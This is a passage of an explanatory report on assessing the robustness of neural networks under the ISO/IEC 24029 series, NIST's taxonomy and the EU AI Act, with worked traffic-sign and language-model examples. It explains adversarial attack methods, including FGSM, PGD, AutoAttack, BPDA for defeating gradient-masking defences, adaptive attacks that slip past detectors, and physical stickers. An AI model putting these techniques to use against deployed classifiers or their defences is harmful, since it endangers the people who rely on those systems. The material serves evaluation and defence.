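Part 2 refers to conditions that can "naturally or adversarially change" in the domain, and it treats both kinds of change alike. The origin of an input makes no difference to a proof, but the result of a statistical test depends on how the tester chooses the inputs.

The draft of Part 3 sorts these cases by domain instead. Fog falls under in-domain robustness if the developer's description of the domain includes it. In the earlier out-of-domain example, a system intended for the German of Germany receives Austrian German. ISO/IEC let the assessor test Austrian German alone, add Swiss German, or cover every form of German outside the intended domain. The purpose is to inform users of the consequences, and such a test doesn't mean that the system is suitable for Austria.

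Another of the draft's out-of-domain examples is a system intended for equal numbers of male and female speakers but used where 80% are male. If it correctly transcribes 90% of men's words and 96% of women's, its accuracy falls from 93% to 91.2%. Every speaker still belongs to the intended domain, and only the proportions have changed. An assessor could therefore calculate this drop from the original results, but could not do so for Austrian German.

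The draft is inconsistent about such cases. Its definition of out-of-domain robustness includes data that is "distributed differently", but it describes robustness to distribution shift under the heading "In-domain robustness assessment". The changed ratio of speakers therefore fits under both. The abbreviation OOD may have caused the confusion, because the draft's list of abbreviations expands it as "out-of-distribution" while the definition concerns the domain. In the draft, a domain is a region of possible inputs, which does not specify the proportions in which they occur.

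Part 1 is clearer, because it distinguishes inputs that follow a different distribution but stay within the domain from inputs in a completely different domain. This matters in practice because the draft requires the organisation to document whether a property is in-domain or out-of-domain. An assessor can avoid the ambiguity by also recording which inputs the test included, in what proportions, and whether anyone chose them to cause errors.

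ISO/IEC always treat adversarial robustness as in-domain, but according to Vassilev and colleagues, adversarial examples can come from inside or outside the distribution on which the developer trained the model. For example, a sign with tiny changes to its pixels looks like any other sign, while one with a sticker could lie outside the domain if the developer described only clean signs.

The NIST taxonomy sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The sticker is an evasion attack, which alters an input to a system already in use. The taxonomy excludes flaws that appear without an attacker, so it does not cover fog or Swedish signs.

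The appearance of an input doesn't always reveal whether there is an attacker, because a dirty lens can blur a picture just as an attacker can. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector for phishing websites was unsure about and identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring instead of calculating an optimal change.

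Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers faults and attacks in separate paragraphs. In the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, paragraph 4 requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Paragraph 5 covers attempts by unauthorised third parties to exploit vulnerabilities, and lists adversarial examples among the attacks that technical solutions must address where appropriate. The Act therefore places adversarial examples under cybersecurity, as the 2020 trustworthiness report did, while the draft of Part 3 places them under robustness.

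| Document | Sticker | Fog | Another country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 2 | Adversarial change in the domain | Natural change in the domain | Covered only if the domain includes the new conditions |
| Draft of Part 3 | In-domain | In-domain, if the domain includes fog | Out-of-domain by definition, but distribution shift also appears under in-domain |
| NIST taxonomy | Evasion attack | Out of scope | Out of scope |
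| Article 15 | Paragraph 5, cybersecurity | Most naturally paragraph 4, robustness | Not named; paragraph 4 is the closest fit |

### Does robustness to attacks carry over to fog?

These distinctions matter because a network that withstands attacks may not cope with fog or foreign signs. One reason is the size of the changes. Researchers usually test attacks on small colour pictures at a radius of up to 8 units. Fog mixes every pixel with light grey. If the mixture is 30% grey with a brightness of 200, a dark pixel rises from 40 to 88, a change of 48 units. A sticker changes only a few pixels, but can change each of them by up to 255 units. A test at a radius of 8 therefore covers neither the fog nor the sticker.

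Older experiments showed that the benefits of adversarial training depend on the type of disturbance. In 2019, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues compared an ordinary classifier with an adversarially trained one on damaged CIFAR-10 pictures. Adversarial training improved accuracy on noisy pictures but reduced it on pictures with fog or low contrast. At the lowest contrast tested, the adversarially trained network was about 55% accurate, and the ordinary one about 85%.

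More recent results on traffic signs support the same conclusion. *From Snow to Rain* (2026) compares training methods on a collection of signs in snow and rain. The best methods use a generative model trained to add weather to a picture. MAT trains the network on the weather it handles worst, while MDA, which needs less computation, adds weather at random. These methods kept 75% accuracy under severe snow and rain, and outperformed both plain and adversarial training. MDA was not significantly worse than MAT at the highest severity. The experiments used a small network and one type of generative model, so the ranking could change with larger systems.

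*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports gains of up to 20 to 30 percentage points for this approach over the best adversarially robust classifiers in difficult natural conditions. Although these are the largest gains rather than the average, they are strong evidence that developers who expect bad weather should train their models for it.

A possible explanation is that networks use faint patterns that an attacker can easily erase but ordinary disturbances leave largely intact. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) points out that a feature that is fragile under attack isn't necessarily fragile under other changes. Its experiments therefore test medical image classifiers separately on corrupted images (for example, with blur, noise or altered contrast) and under attack at a radius of 4/255.

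Moving to another country can cause a further problem if a network has learned a misleading cue. Suppose that in 95% of the training pictures, signs for 100 stand beside a crash barrier and signs for 50 don't. A network that looks only at the barrier gets 95% right on similar pictures, but only 50% right in a country where barriers are equally common beside both signs. Earlier research found that adversarial training makes networks less robust to this kind of shift. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) confirms the trade-off but also identifies conditions in which adversarial perturbations help. Because adversarial training can either help or harm, its effect on a particular shift should be measured.

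Researchers also disagree about whether robustness to one shift in the data carries over to another. In 2020, Taori and colleagues tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions and found that robustness to artificial changes often brought little or no robustness to natural differences between datasets. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025), Jeon, Choi and colleagues evaluated 26 algorithms on 168 pairs of training and test conditions, with more than 100,000 models in total, and found instead that models that do better under one shift tend to do better under others.

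The disagreement may come partly from how robustness was measured. Taori and colleagues counted only gains beyond what a network's ordinary accuracy would predict, so a network that was simply better at everything did not count as more robust. The broader tendency that Jeon and colleagues report is useful to a buyer choosing between two cameras, but it doesn't replace a test on Swedish signs. They also found that two shifts together usually reduce performance more than one does, so the assessor should include Swedish signs in fog.

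Artificial corruptions are still the most easily repeated test of natural disturbances. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) applies the established set of 15, including fog, frost and motion blur, to networks that label every part of a picture. Each corruption has five levels of severity, which gives 75 conditions. An assessor has good reason to run all the levels, because *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) found that one model's advantage over another can disappear when the same shift becomes only slightly stronger.

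### Two sentences on measuring attacks

The draft of Part 3 mentions adversarial testing as one way to measure a performance drop. As with random noise, the draft's decision rule doesn't fit this kind of testing, because adversarial robustness is in-domain.

The subclause on measuring adversarial robustness consists of two sentences at the end of the clause on datasets. According to the first, an assessor can measure the misclassification rate under "a fixed maximum input perturbation". The second lists methods for creating the perturbation: the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), Projected Gradient Descent (PGD) and "Mechanistic Interpretability techniques of trace variation analysis". It contains no requirements or thresholds and does not specify a distance measure.

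FGSM takes a single step. The gradient of the network's error L shows, for each input value, whether the error grows if the value rises or falls. The attack moves every value by the full radius in the harmful direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x))

This is how the 30,000 small changes in the first car example added up and turned "car" into "airplane". The method works well if the network is almost linear within the radius. If it isn't, the best direction can change along the way, and a single large step can miss the failure.

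PGD takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ)))

Here α is the step size, and "clip" resets any value that is more than ε from its original to the nearest value within that limit. Testers often repeat the attack from several random starting points within the radius, because a single run can end at a point where no small step increases the error.

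Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internal elements produce its answers. It could help an attacker find elements that are easy to disturb, but it is a field of research, not an attack algorithm. "Trace variation analysis" is not an established name for an attack algorithm. The draft neither defines it nor cites a source, so two laboratories could not be expected to run the same test. The committee should define the technique or delete it.

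The result can depend on the choice of attack. Madry and colleagues adversarially trained a CIFAR-10 classifier and attacked it at a radius of 8/255, in the work that made PGD the usual attack. Croce and Hein later attacked the same classifier with AutoAttack, which combines four attacks. The approximate misclassification rates were as follows.

| Attack | Misclassified |
|---|---|
| None | 13% |
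| FGSM | 44% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 54% |
| AutoAttack | 56% |

If an organisation sets the threshold at 50%, the network passes with FGSM and fails with PGD and AutoAttack, and the draft allows the organisation to use either FGSM or PGD. A report should also include the error rate without an attack, because the 13% of pictures that the network gets wrong anyway count towards every figure in the table. AutoAttack therefore caused about 43 percentage points of the 56%.

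### Gradient masking

FGSM and PGD both rely on a network's gradients. In gradient masking, those gradients don't point in a useful direction for the attack, so the network looks more robust than it is.

The two-input network from the earlier examples shows how this can happen. It labels a sample "car" when its output y is positive, and y is 1.2 for the sample (1, 0.6). Suppose the developer rounds both inputs to the nearest 0.1 before they enter the network, and the label must be stable at a radius of 0.7.

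1. The assessor runs FGSM. A very small change to an input doesn't alter its rounded value, so the gradient is zero. The attack leaves the sample at (1, 0.6), the label stays "car", and the network passes.
2. The assessor runs PGD from a random starting point. The gradient is zero there as well, so the attack never moves. It finds a failure only if the starting point is already one, which happens about 11% of the time.
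3. The assessor takes the rounding into account and calculates the gradient as if the step weren't there. The gradient now shows that lowering x₂ reduces y. A single step of 0.7 leads to (1, −0.1), where the network, with the rounding back in place, gives y = −0.2. The label is "airplane", and the network fails.

With two inputs, twenty random starts would find a failure about 90% of the time. In a picture with thousands of values, failures usually take up far too little of the permitted region for random starts to find them.

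The calculation in the third step is a simple form of Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. Vassilev and colleagues report that this technique defeated several published defences that relied on masked gradients. Quantization can also mask gradients by accident, because it rounds values inside the network. An assessor who attacks an 8-bit version directly may therefore overestimate its robustness. Vassilev and colleagues warn that the errors from low precision reduce adversarial robustness.

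Some signs of masking are easy to check for. PGD should find nearly as many failures as FGSM, or more, and an attack with an unlimited radius should succeed on every picture, because it could replace a picture of a car with one of an airplane. If either check fails, the attack is probably not working and the misclassification rate is meaningless.

### Why researchers combine and adapt attacks

An attack can miss failures, so the measured misclassification rate is a lower limit on the true rate, and running more attacks can only raise that limit. For example, if one attack fools a network on 300 of 1,000 pictures and another fools it on 280, with 230 in common, then at least 350 of the pictures are vulnerable.

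AutoAttack combines four attacks, three of which are based on gradients. The fourth makes random changes and uses only the network's scores, so masked gradients don't affect it. In 2020, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published networks. In all but one case, the accuracy under attack was lower than the developers had reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses AutoAttack to publicly rank robust classifiers by the share of pictures they still classify correctly under attack. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, the best published figure at the end of 2020 was about 66%. By 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues had reached about 74%, with an accuracy of about 94% on unaltered pictures. They estimated that people would classify about 90% of the attacked pictures correctly. Developers can submit new networks at any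 time, so the online ranking is a better source for current comparisons than these figures.

Developers can build a defence that happens to stop exactly the attacks in a fixed combination, so Croce and colleagues also accept results from adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. For example, if a developer adds a detector that rejects suspicious pictures, a standard attack doesn't account for it, but an adaptive one searches for a picture that gets the wrong label and also passes the detector. Vassilev and colleagues cite one study that bypassed ten detection methods and another that broke 13 defences with attacks adapted to each.

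Adaptive attacks are hard to standardise because they depend on the tester's skill, so two laboratories can get different results for the same network. Under Part 1's classification, this makes them closer to an empirical method than a statistical one. The draft requires neither a combination of attacks such as AutoAttack nor an adaptive attack. A reasonable compromise would be to require the combination as a minimum and add an adaptive attack whenever the system has a special defence, such as a detector or a rounding step.

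Attack tests also need a realistic limit on what the attacker can do. Assessors normally give the attacker full knowledge of the network, which is the right choice for finding the worst case. According to Vassilev and colleagues, even recent attacks that use only the network's outputs typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

For the sign camera, a limit of 8 units per pixel would cover an attacker who can alter the digital picture, but not one who puts a sticker on the sign. A test for the sticker should instead limit the area it covers and allow any colour within that area. The attack also has to work from different distances and angles and in different light, so the assessor should search for a design that succeeds on average across these conditions, then print it and try it on a real sign.

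## What can an assessor claim after an assessment?

Suppose an assessor has proved that a sign-reading camera is stable for some pictures and has also tested it in fog. Buyers rely on how the assessor words the result, and suppliers may cite the result as evidence that they meet legal duties such as those in Article 15 of the EU AI Act. For each kind of evidence, the table gives a claim it supports and a stronger claim it doesn't.

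| Evidence | Supports | Does not support | Report with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local proof | "No change of up to one unit per colour value alters the label of this picture." | "The network is stable on similar pictures." | Picture, radius, distance measure, network file, number format, tool and version |
| Global proof | "For every input in the stated ranges, the network obeys this rule." | "The aircraft will not collide." | Input ranges, exact rule, number format, tool and version |
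| Inconclusive run | "The tool did not decide the property within 100 seconds." | "The network is probably stable", or "The network failed" | Time limit, computer, share of runs without an answer |
| Performance drop under its threshold | "Accuracy was 2 points lower in fog, and the limit was 3." | "The network reads signs well in fog." | Both accuracy figures, datasets, margin of error, reasons for the limit |
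| Bounded failure rate | "With 95% confidence, the network fails on fewer than 1% of inputs drawn in this way." | "It fails on fewer than 1% of the signs it meets on the road." | Number of tests and failures, method of drawing the inputs |
| Comparison of two networks | "At this radius, the tool proved more pictures stable for A than for B." | "A is robust enough to use." | Task, domain and objective, tool settings, number of training runs |
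| Field trial | "In six weeks at three sites, drivers found 85 of 100 warnings satisfactory." | "Drivers elsewhere would say the same." | Sites, period, users, how far the judges disagreed |

A claim of failure needs less evidence than a claim of success, because a single reproducible counterexample is enough, whichever method found it.

Generalising from individual results always adds uncertainty, even when the results are proofs. If a tool proves a property for all of 1,000 randomly chosen pictures, an assessor can claim with 95% confidence that the property is false for at most about 0.3% of pictures from the same source. Relevance results are harder to generalise, because each analysis covers one input and a person has to interpret the result. ISO warns in the draft of Part 3 that extending these interpretations to the whole domain amplifies the bias of the people who made them.

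### No pass mark

ISO and IEC describe how to set and apply a threshold but leave its value to the organisation. Clause 5 of Part 2 requires a sensitivity criterion to state its thresholds but gives no figures for them. In the draft of Part 3, the organisation defines the domain, the property and the threshold, and the text sets no minimum figure that a network must achieve. If the result meets the threshold, the draft requires the organisation to consider the system "robust along that property".

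An assessor can therefore describe a network in the same terms whether the threshold it met was lenient or strict. Suppose a classifier reads 97% of speed-limit signs correctly in clear weather and 93% in fog, and two carmakers are each considering it for a display that reminds drivers of the limit.

- The first allows a drop of 5 points. Its current camera loses 6 points in fog, and customers have not complained.
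- The second allows a drop of 2 points. Its surveys show that drivers rely on the display most when they can't see the signs themselves.

Both companies fixed their limits before the test and documented reasons based on the use case and existing knowledge, as ISO requires. The network is robust to fog under the first company's limit but not under the second's. More testing wouldn't settle the disagreement, because both companies accept that the drop is 4 points.

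A company can also make the test easier by narrowing the domain. If the first company limits its domain to light fog, in which the network loses only 1 point, the network passes the second company's limit too. A data sheet should therefore give a result such as "lost 4 points in fog with visibility down to 100 metres, against a limit of 5" instead of "robust to fog".

### Method, criterion and safety

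Readers of a supplier's brochure can easily confuse the claims that the assessment followed the standard's method, that the network met the stated criterion, and that the system is safe.

An auditor can check from the documents whether the assessment followed the method, for example by confirming that the organisation set its thresholds before the tests and justified its choice of data. This check covers the assessor's work, so an assessment can follow the method perfectly and still conclude that the network failed.

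A finding on whether the network met the criterion applies only to the version tested. Part 1 calls this check verification, meaning confirmation that "specified requirements have been fulfilled". Validation confirms that the requirements for a specific intended use have been fulfilled. A laboratory can confirm the result by repeating the test, but that doesn't show that the criterion was sensible.

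Safety depends on the rest of the car, the driver and the road. A camera that misreads one sign in 20 may be acceptable if it only feeds a display, while one that misreads one in 1,000 may be dangerous if the car brakes hard after every misreading. Even a reachability proof covers only the failure states and the environment model specified for it.

A certification body could certify the first two statements. For the second, the certificate would have to name the network version and the criterion, including the threshold. A claim of safety needs a safety standard and an analysis of the whole system. If a product carries only the words "conforms to ISO/IEC 24029-2", a buyer should assume they refer to the method.

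### Certification and accredited testing

Certification means that an independent body confirms that a product, process, organisation or person meets specified requirements. Accreditation means that a higher authority has confirmed that this body is competent. *適合性評価サブワーキンググループ（適合性評価 SWG） 2025 年度活動報告書* (2026), a report by Japan's AI Safety Institute on conformity assessment, explains this distinction and reviews the existing schemes.

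No one appears to offer certification or accredited testing against Part 2 or Part 3, though a laboratory could offer either without much publicity. This is unsurprising for Part 3, which is apparently still a draft, but Part 2 has been available since 2023. The "Get Certified" box beside Part 2 on the online shop iTeh Standards is not evidence of an offer, because it contains sponsored listings and a similar box appears beside CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC/TR 17894* (2025), a technical report on AI conformity assessment.

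BSI offers the closest service, a voluntary audit that checks whether a company has accurately reported its performance figures, including those for robustness. One client makes software that helps eye doctors with diagnosis. BSI lists Part 1 among the standards it bases the service on, but Part 1 contains no requirements. The audit can therefore support a claim that the figures are accurate, which is useful to a buyer, but not a claim that the system performs well enough.

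According to The Asia Business Daily's *Dong-Eui University Busan IT Convergence Components Research Institute Expands AI Sector*, the South Korean institute added a related document, ISO/IEC TS 4213, on measuring classification performance, to its accredited scope. The newspaper also reported that a Korean certification forum designated the institute to test AI system quality. Such a laboratory should be able to measure how much a network's accuracy drops between clear weather and fog, but TS 4213 would not cover judging whether that drop is acceptable.

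The forum has designated laboratories for six AI standards, according to GCA Korea's *Second General Meeting of the Industrial Artificial Intelligence International Certification Forum Held*. The forum issued its first certificate to Hyundai Autoever for a vision system that detects surface defects. GCA Korea does not name the six standards, so Part 2 could be among them.

Most other certificates concern how an organisation works. SGS (2025), a testing and inspection company, issued what it calls the world's first certificate for ISO/IEC 5259-3, on managing data quality. Certification bodies also certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. The French testing institute LNE certifies the processes by which a company designs, develops, evaluates and maintains AI functions. Its auditors return after 12 and 24 months, and the certificate is due for renewal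 after three years. LNE's *Certification of processes for AI* states that the scheme is not meant to define requirements for the AI functions themselves. Two companies with the same certificate can therefore sell networks that differ greatly in robustness.

Japan AISI argues that management-system certification alone is not enough for adequate AI governance, and that one-off assessments are poorly suited to systems that keep changing. SC 42 is developing ISO/IEC 42007, a framework for assessing the conformity of AI systems. Japan AISI doubts that assessors will use it directly, but expects discussion of how to combine it with standards suited to evaluating a system. The 24029 series would be an obvious candidate for evaluating robustness.

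A certification scheme could also supply the missing pass marks. Billeter (2024), in *Certification scheme for AI based systems*, proposed a Swiss scheme that covers four dimensions of trustworthiness, including reliability. The scheme draws on 38 standards and lists 95 measuring techniques, according to Denzel, Forster and colleagues (2025) in *certAInty*. The Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW) reports that CertX, a Swiss certification company, already uses the scheme as a basis for assessing AI products. One trial case was detecting construction vehicles in different weather. Whoever runs such a scheme could set one pass mark for all products of that type, so that suppliers would no longer choose their own.

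### A model conclusion

The left column below is a conclusion for a fictional traffic-sign classifier. The right column shows what each clause rests on.

| Conclusion | Rests on |
|---|---|
| 1. This assessment concerns version 2.3 of the classifier, running in single precision on the production processor. | Configuration records |
| 2. The intended domain is German speed-limit signs at least 40 pixels high, in daylight, with visibility of at least 100 metres. | The manufacturer's decision |
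| 3. For 930 of 1,000 randomly chosen test pictures, a tool proved that no change of up to one unit (of 255) per colour value leads to a wrong label. It found counterexamples for 48 pictures and did not decide 22 within 100 seconds each. The proofs assume exact arithmetic. | Mathematical proof, and trust in the tool |
| 4. On 2,000 scenes with and without simulated fog, accuracy fell from 97% to 95%. The drop was 2.0 points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 2.8). | A sample, and the likeness of simulated to real fog |
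| 5. Before the tests, the manufacturer required at least 900 proofs and a drop of less than 3 points. Annex A gives its reasons. | Judgement |
| 6. The classifier met both criteria. | A comparison of clauses 3 and 4 with clause 5 |
| 7. Every three months, the manufacturer will collect pictures from cars in use and repeat both tests against the same limits. | A commitment |
| 8. The assessment did not cover stickers, snow, foreign signs or the car's reaction to a wrong label. It does not establish that the car is safe. | The test records |

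The third clause concerns only the 1,000 pictures. The assessor could add that, with 95% confidence, the tool would succeed on more than 91% of pictures from the same source. That claim would be a statistical estimate, even though each of the tool's successes is a proof.

The seventh clause adds no evidence about version 2.3, and it gives little assurance unless the manufacturer states the size of the new samples. With 200 scenes instead of 2,000, the margin of error on the drop would grow from about 0.8 to 2.6 points, so a network just as good as before could easily appear to break the 3-point limit.

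If the manufacturer changes the weights, the results in clauses 3, 4 and 6 no longer apply. For a network that keeps learning in use, ISO requires assessing the updated network on both the new and the previous data distributions. This would show, for example, whether a camera that has adapted to winter has become worse at reading signs in summer.

To claim that the assessment followed the draft of Part 3, the assessor would need to do further work, including a statistical test of meaningful combinations of disturbances, such as fog together with sensor noise. The classifier can meet the manufacturer's criteria without that work.

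### Do thresholds set by the organisation empty the standard?

A critic could say that a standard without pass marks lets suppliers choose what counts as passing. A supplier with a weak network can set a lenient limit, give a plausible reason for it and truthfully report that the network is robust with respect to the chosen property. A competitor with a better network and a stricter limit may have to report a failure. A buyer who sees only the verdicts would then choose the weaker network.

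No single limit could suit every use. Part 1 calls the evaluation of robustness "case-specific" because organisations and situations need different goals and metrics. If a film recommender gets worse when a user's taste changes, the user may watch a film they don't enjoy. Under certification guidance for large aircraft, a failure condition with catastrophic effects should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that by testing alone would take some three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without such a failure. Holding a film recommender to the same limit would keep it off the market.

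This is a good reason not to set one universal threshold, but it doesn't explain why the rules on justifying a threshold are so loose. ISO already ties the frequency of monitoring to the organisation's risk assessment, and could tie the threshold to it too. It could also require suppliers who call a network robust to publish the threshold and the measured value. The draft requires documentation of the threshold but doesn't require the supplier to show it to buyers.

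Even so, a limit set in advance is harder to change after a bad result, and anyone with access to the documentation can judge whether the limit was too generous.

Safety standards set stricter limits for particular uses. IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, has four levels, the strictest of which requires a safety function in continuous use to fail dangerously less than once in 100 million hours. For software, however, the standard prescribes development techniques instead of a failure rate, so it gives no limit for a network's performance in fog. According to GGBA, an agency that promotes investment in western Switzerland, third-party certifiers of robots and other physical AI already use IEC 61508 and ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety. For road vehicles, an assessor should also consult ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on safety and AI.

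A safety analysis can turn a limit for the whole system into one for the network. Suppose a carmaker uses the classifier from the model conclusion to set the car's speed automatically, and tolerates one wrong speed setting in 10,000 hours of driving. The car passes 20 signs an hour, and a comparison with map data catches all but one in 1,000 misreadings. In 10,000 hours the car passes 200,000 signs, so the classifier may misread at most 0.5% of them:

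200,000 × 0.005 × 0.001 = 1.

The classifier misreads 3% of signs even in clear weather, which would cause about six wrong settings in that time. It met both of the manufacturer's robustness criteria, but it is not accurate enough for this use.

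## Can the standards be applied to language and generative models?

A language model predicts the next piece of a text from everything before it, and a chatbot writes its answers by repeating this step. Language models are a kind of generative AI system. A draft amendment to ISO's AI vocabulary defines such a system as one based on techniques and models "that aim to generate new content" (ISO, 2025). Language models are also neural networks, so they fall within the scope of the 24029 series. But most examples in the series involve a network that returns a label or a number, and a method that works for those may not work for a free-text answer.

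### Text in Parts 2 and 3

In Part 2, ISO (2023) uses text to explain the difference between a bounded domain, which contains finitely many objects, and an unbounded one. There are finitely many pictures of a given size, but infinitely many English sentences. ISO solves this by describing each text by an attribute with a limit, such as maximum sentence length. If a system accepts up to 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000, the number of possible inputs is finite, though it has about 5,000 digits. Nearly all of these inputs are gibberish, so a length limit does little to describe the texts the system has to handle.

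Attributes can also be non-numerical, such as the words in a sentence. A developer can create a new input by replacing a word, such as "good" with "great", much as they can by rotating a photograph. But word replacement has no intermediate steps, whereas a photograph can be rotated by any angle.

Part 2 describes transformers as having an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output. Most of today's chatbots use only a decoder. Part 2 cites a verification method that appears to be one Shi and colleagues published in 2020. They tested it on classifiers with at most three layers that labeled reviews as positive or negative, allowing changes to one or two words. This shows that formal methods can handle some text classifiers, but it is not evidence about text generators.

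The draft of Part 3 names text and speech among its data types. ISO takes three examples from CheckList, the 2020 method for testing language software:

- Swap neighbouring characters at random to imitate typing errors, and check whether the output changes.
- Add a random web address to the end of a social media post, and check that the output stays the same.
- Add a positive phrase to the end of a text, and check that a sentiment classifier's confidence in "positive" rises, or at least doesn't fall by more than a set amount.

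Only some of the draft's language examples have a fixed correct answer. Speech transcription does, because the speaker said particular words. Sentiment classification usually does too, if people agree on the label. The typo and web address tests don't use the correct answer, but they need outputs that a program can compare. The third test specifies only whether the confidence should rise or fall.

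A chatbot's answer fits none of these patterns. The chatbot might reply "Yes, you can return them" to a question and "Yes, returns are fine" to the same question with a typo. An exact comparison would count the different wording as a failure.

### Seven obstacles

Suppose a shop uses a general-purpose language model to answer customers' questions about returns. The table shows how seven obstacles affect an assessment of this assistant.

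| Obstacle | Formal proof | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No single right output | Defeated for free text | Needs judges or a narrower question |
| No agreed measure of "same meaning" | Possible only with a substitute, such as a list of synonyms | Needs people to check the paraphrases |
| Discrete inputs | More complicated | Makes the worst case harder to find |
| Random sampling of outputs | More complicated | Needs repeated runs |
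| No intended domain | Defeated for the model as a whole | Possible for one application at a time |
| Scale | Defeated for today's large models | Costs more |
| Hidden weights | Defeated for an outside assessor | Rules out methods that need gradients |

Nobody has a formula for "a helpful and correct answer", so there is no output condition to prove. Automatic metrics are poor substitutes. ROUGE-1, for example, originally measured the share of words in a reference answer that also appear in the system's answer. If the reference is "You can return the item", the answer "Yes, sending it back is fine" scores 0%, while "You can never return the item" scores 100%. An assessor can avoid this problem by checking only whether the assistant grants or refuses the return.

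"Can I return headphones once I've opened them?" means the same as "Can I return opened headphones?", but "Can I return headphones that arrived open?" doesn't. People can usually tell whether a rewording keeps the meaning, so testing is possible, but a proof of robustness needs an exact rule for which rewordings are permitted.

A language model's inputs are discrete tokens, but the model converts each one into a list of numbers, called a vector, and an assessor could try to put a perturbation radius around that vector. Suppose "good" is (1.0, 0.5), "great" is (1.3, 0.6) and "bad" is (0.9, 0.3). A radius of 0.35 around "good" includes both "great" and "bad", so the robustness property would require a classifier to give a review the same label when "bad" replaces "good". Real vectors are much longer, but words with opposite meanings often have vectors that are close together because the words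 occur in similar sentences.

**Sampling.** Chatbots usually choose each token at random from the likely candidates. If a chatbot answers "yes" to the same question 90% of the time, two runs disagree 18% of the time. A test that compares one run of each wording would record an 18% failure rate even if the wording had no effect. The assessor therefore has to measure how often identical prompts produce different answers. For a proof, the assessor can switch off the random choice or make a claim about the probabilities instead.

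A model sold for writing poems, computer programs and legal letters has no obvious attributes that could define its domain. The domain of a shop's AI assistant could be defined by language, length and topic, for example as English questions of up to 50 words about the shop's return policy. Customers can still type anything, so an out-of-domain test could check whether the assistant declines to give medical advice.

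The leading verification tool already has difficulty verifying vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters, while a large language model can have hundreds of billions. Each token the model generates becomes part of its next input, so a proof about a whole answer resembles a reachability proof with hundreds of steps.

Many companies provide access to their models only over the internet and keep the weights hidden. An outside assessor can still do what ISO calls closed-box testing, which relies on inputs and outputs. These are enough to measure performance drops and run targeted tests, but FGSM, PGD and the separability scores normally need gradients. The provider may also change the model without notice, so the assessor should record the model version and date for every test.

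### How much does the wording matter?

Older models could be very sensitive to the format of a prompt. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues found that changing details such as spacing and punctuation in the examples given to LLaMA-2-13B could shift its accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

In 2025, Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. They concluded that much of the models' apparent sensitivity to the prompt came from rigid scoring, which marked correct answers as wrong when the model phrased them unexpectedly. The results varied much less when another language model judged the answers by their meaning. A robustness report should therefore explain how the assessor scored the answers, and people should check a sample of the scores.

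Better scoring doesn't explain all the differences, especially when a system acts instead of only answering. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) summarises a study of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as changing a customer's booking. The researchers evaluated 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task. They varied three things:

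- the prompts, by rewording them without changing the meaning
- the environment, for example by changing data formats or reordering fields
- the infrastructure, by introducing errors and timeouts.

The agents often handled technical faults well, but a reworded request could still make them fail or take a different action. As with image classifiers, robustness to one kind of change did not guarantee robustness to another.

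The repeated runs also showed differences that can't be seen in an average success rate. Suppose two agents each succeed 70% of the time. The first always fails on the same 30% of tasks, so a company can find those tasks and give them to a person. The second has a 70% chance of success on every task, so it succeeds in all five runs on only about 17% of them, and nobody can predict which attempt will fail.

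Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but an overall measure of consistency, robustness and predictability improved only slightly. The researchers call their findings preliminary because they used few benchmarks. The comparison over time also leaves out models released in 2026, so a buyer of a current system should repeat the test instead of relying on these results.

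### Certificates against changed words

An assessor can prove that certain word substitutions cannot change a text classifier's label. One method uses a list of permitted substitutes for each word. If "good" may become only "great", the assessor can draw a box around the vectors for the two words, with the first number between 1.0 and 1.3 and the second between 0.5 and 0.6, which excludes "bad". Interval arithmetic then carries the boxes for all the words through the network.

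This covers many texts at once. A 20-word sentence with five substitutes for each word has 6²⁰ versions, about 3.7 quadrillion. In 2019, Robin Jia and colleagues used such bounds to train classifiers of film reviews. Their networks kept 75% accuracy under the most harmful substitutions the researchers could find, compared with 8% for normally trained networks. The proof's value depends on the list of substitutes, because a word that suits one sentence can change the meaning of another.

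Another method, related to randomized smoothing, needs only the classifier's outputs. It makes many copies of a text, hides most of the words in each copy at random, classifies the copies and takes the majority vote. Suppose a review has 20 words, each copy shows four of them, and at least 85% of all possible copies would get the label "positive". Replacing one word can affect only the 20% of copies that show it, so at least 65% would still get that label and the majority would not change.

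1. An attacker replaces one word. It is visible in 4/20, or 20%, of the copies. The other copies are the same as before, so at least 85 − 20 = 65% still get the label, and the majority holds.
2. An attacker replaces two words. At least one is visible in about 37% of the copies. Only 48% are now certain to get the label, so there is no guarantee.

The assessor estimates the 85% from a sample, so the certificate holds with a stated confidence. Zeng and colleagues reported in 2021 that this method could certify more than half of a collection of news articles against any change to five words, and more than half of a collection of film reviews against any change to two words.

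Certifying a sentiment classifier against every one-word change also has a drawback, because some changes should alter the label. Replacing "not" with "very" in "This film is not good" reverses the meaning, but the certificate would guarantee that the label stays "negative".

In the VNN-COMP benchmark of small sentence classifiers, a separate language model first converts each sentence into numbers, and the verification tools check only the network that classifies those numbers. The proofs cover regions of these numbers, so someone still has to check which sentences fall inside those regions.

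### Statistical certificates over prompts

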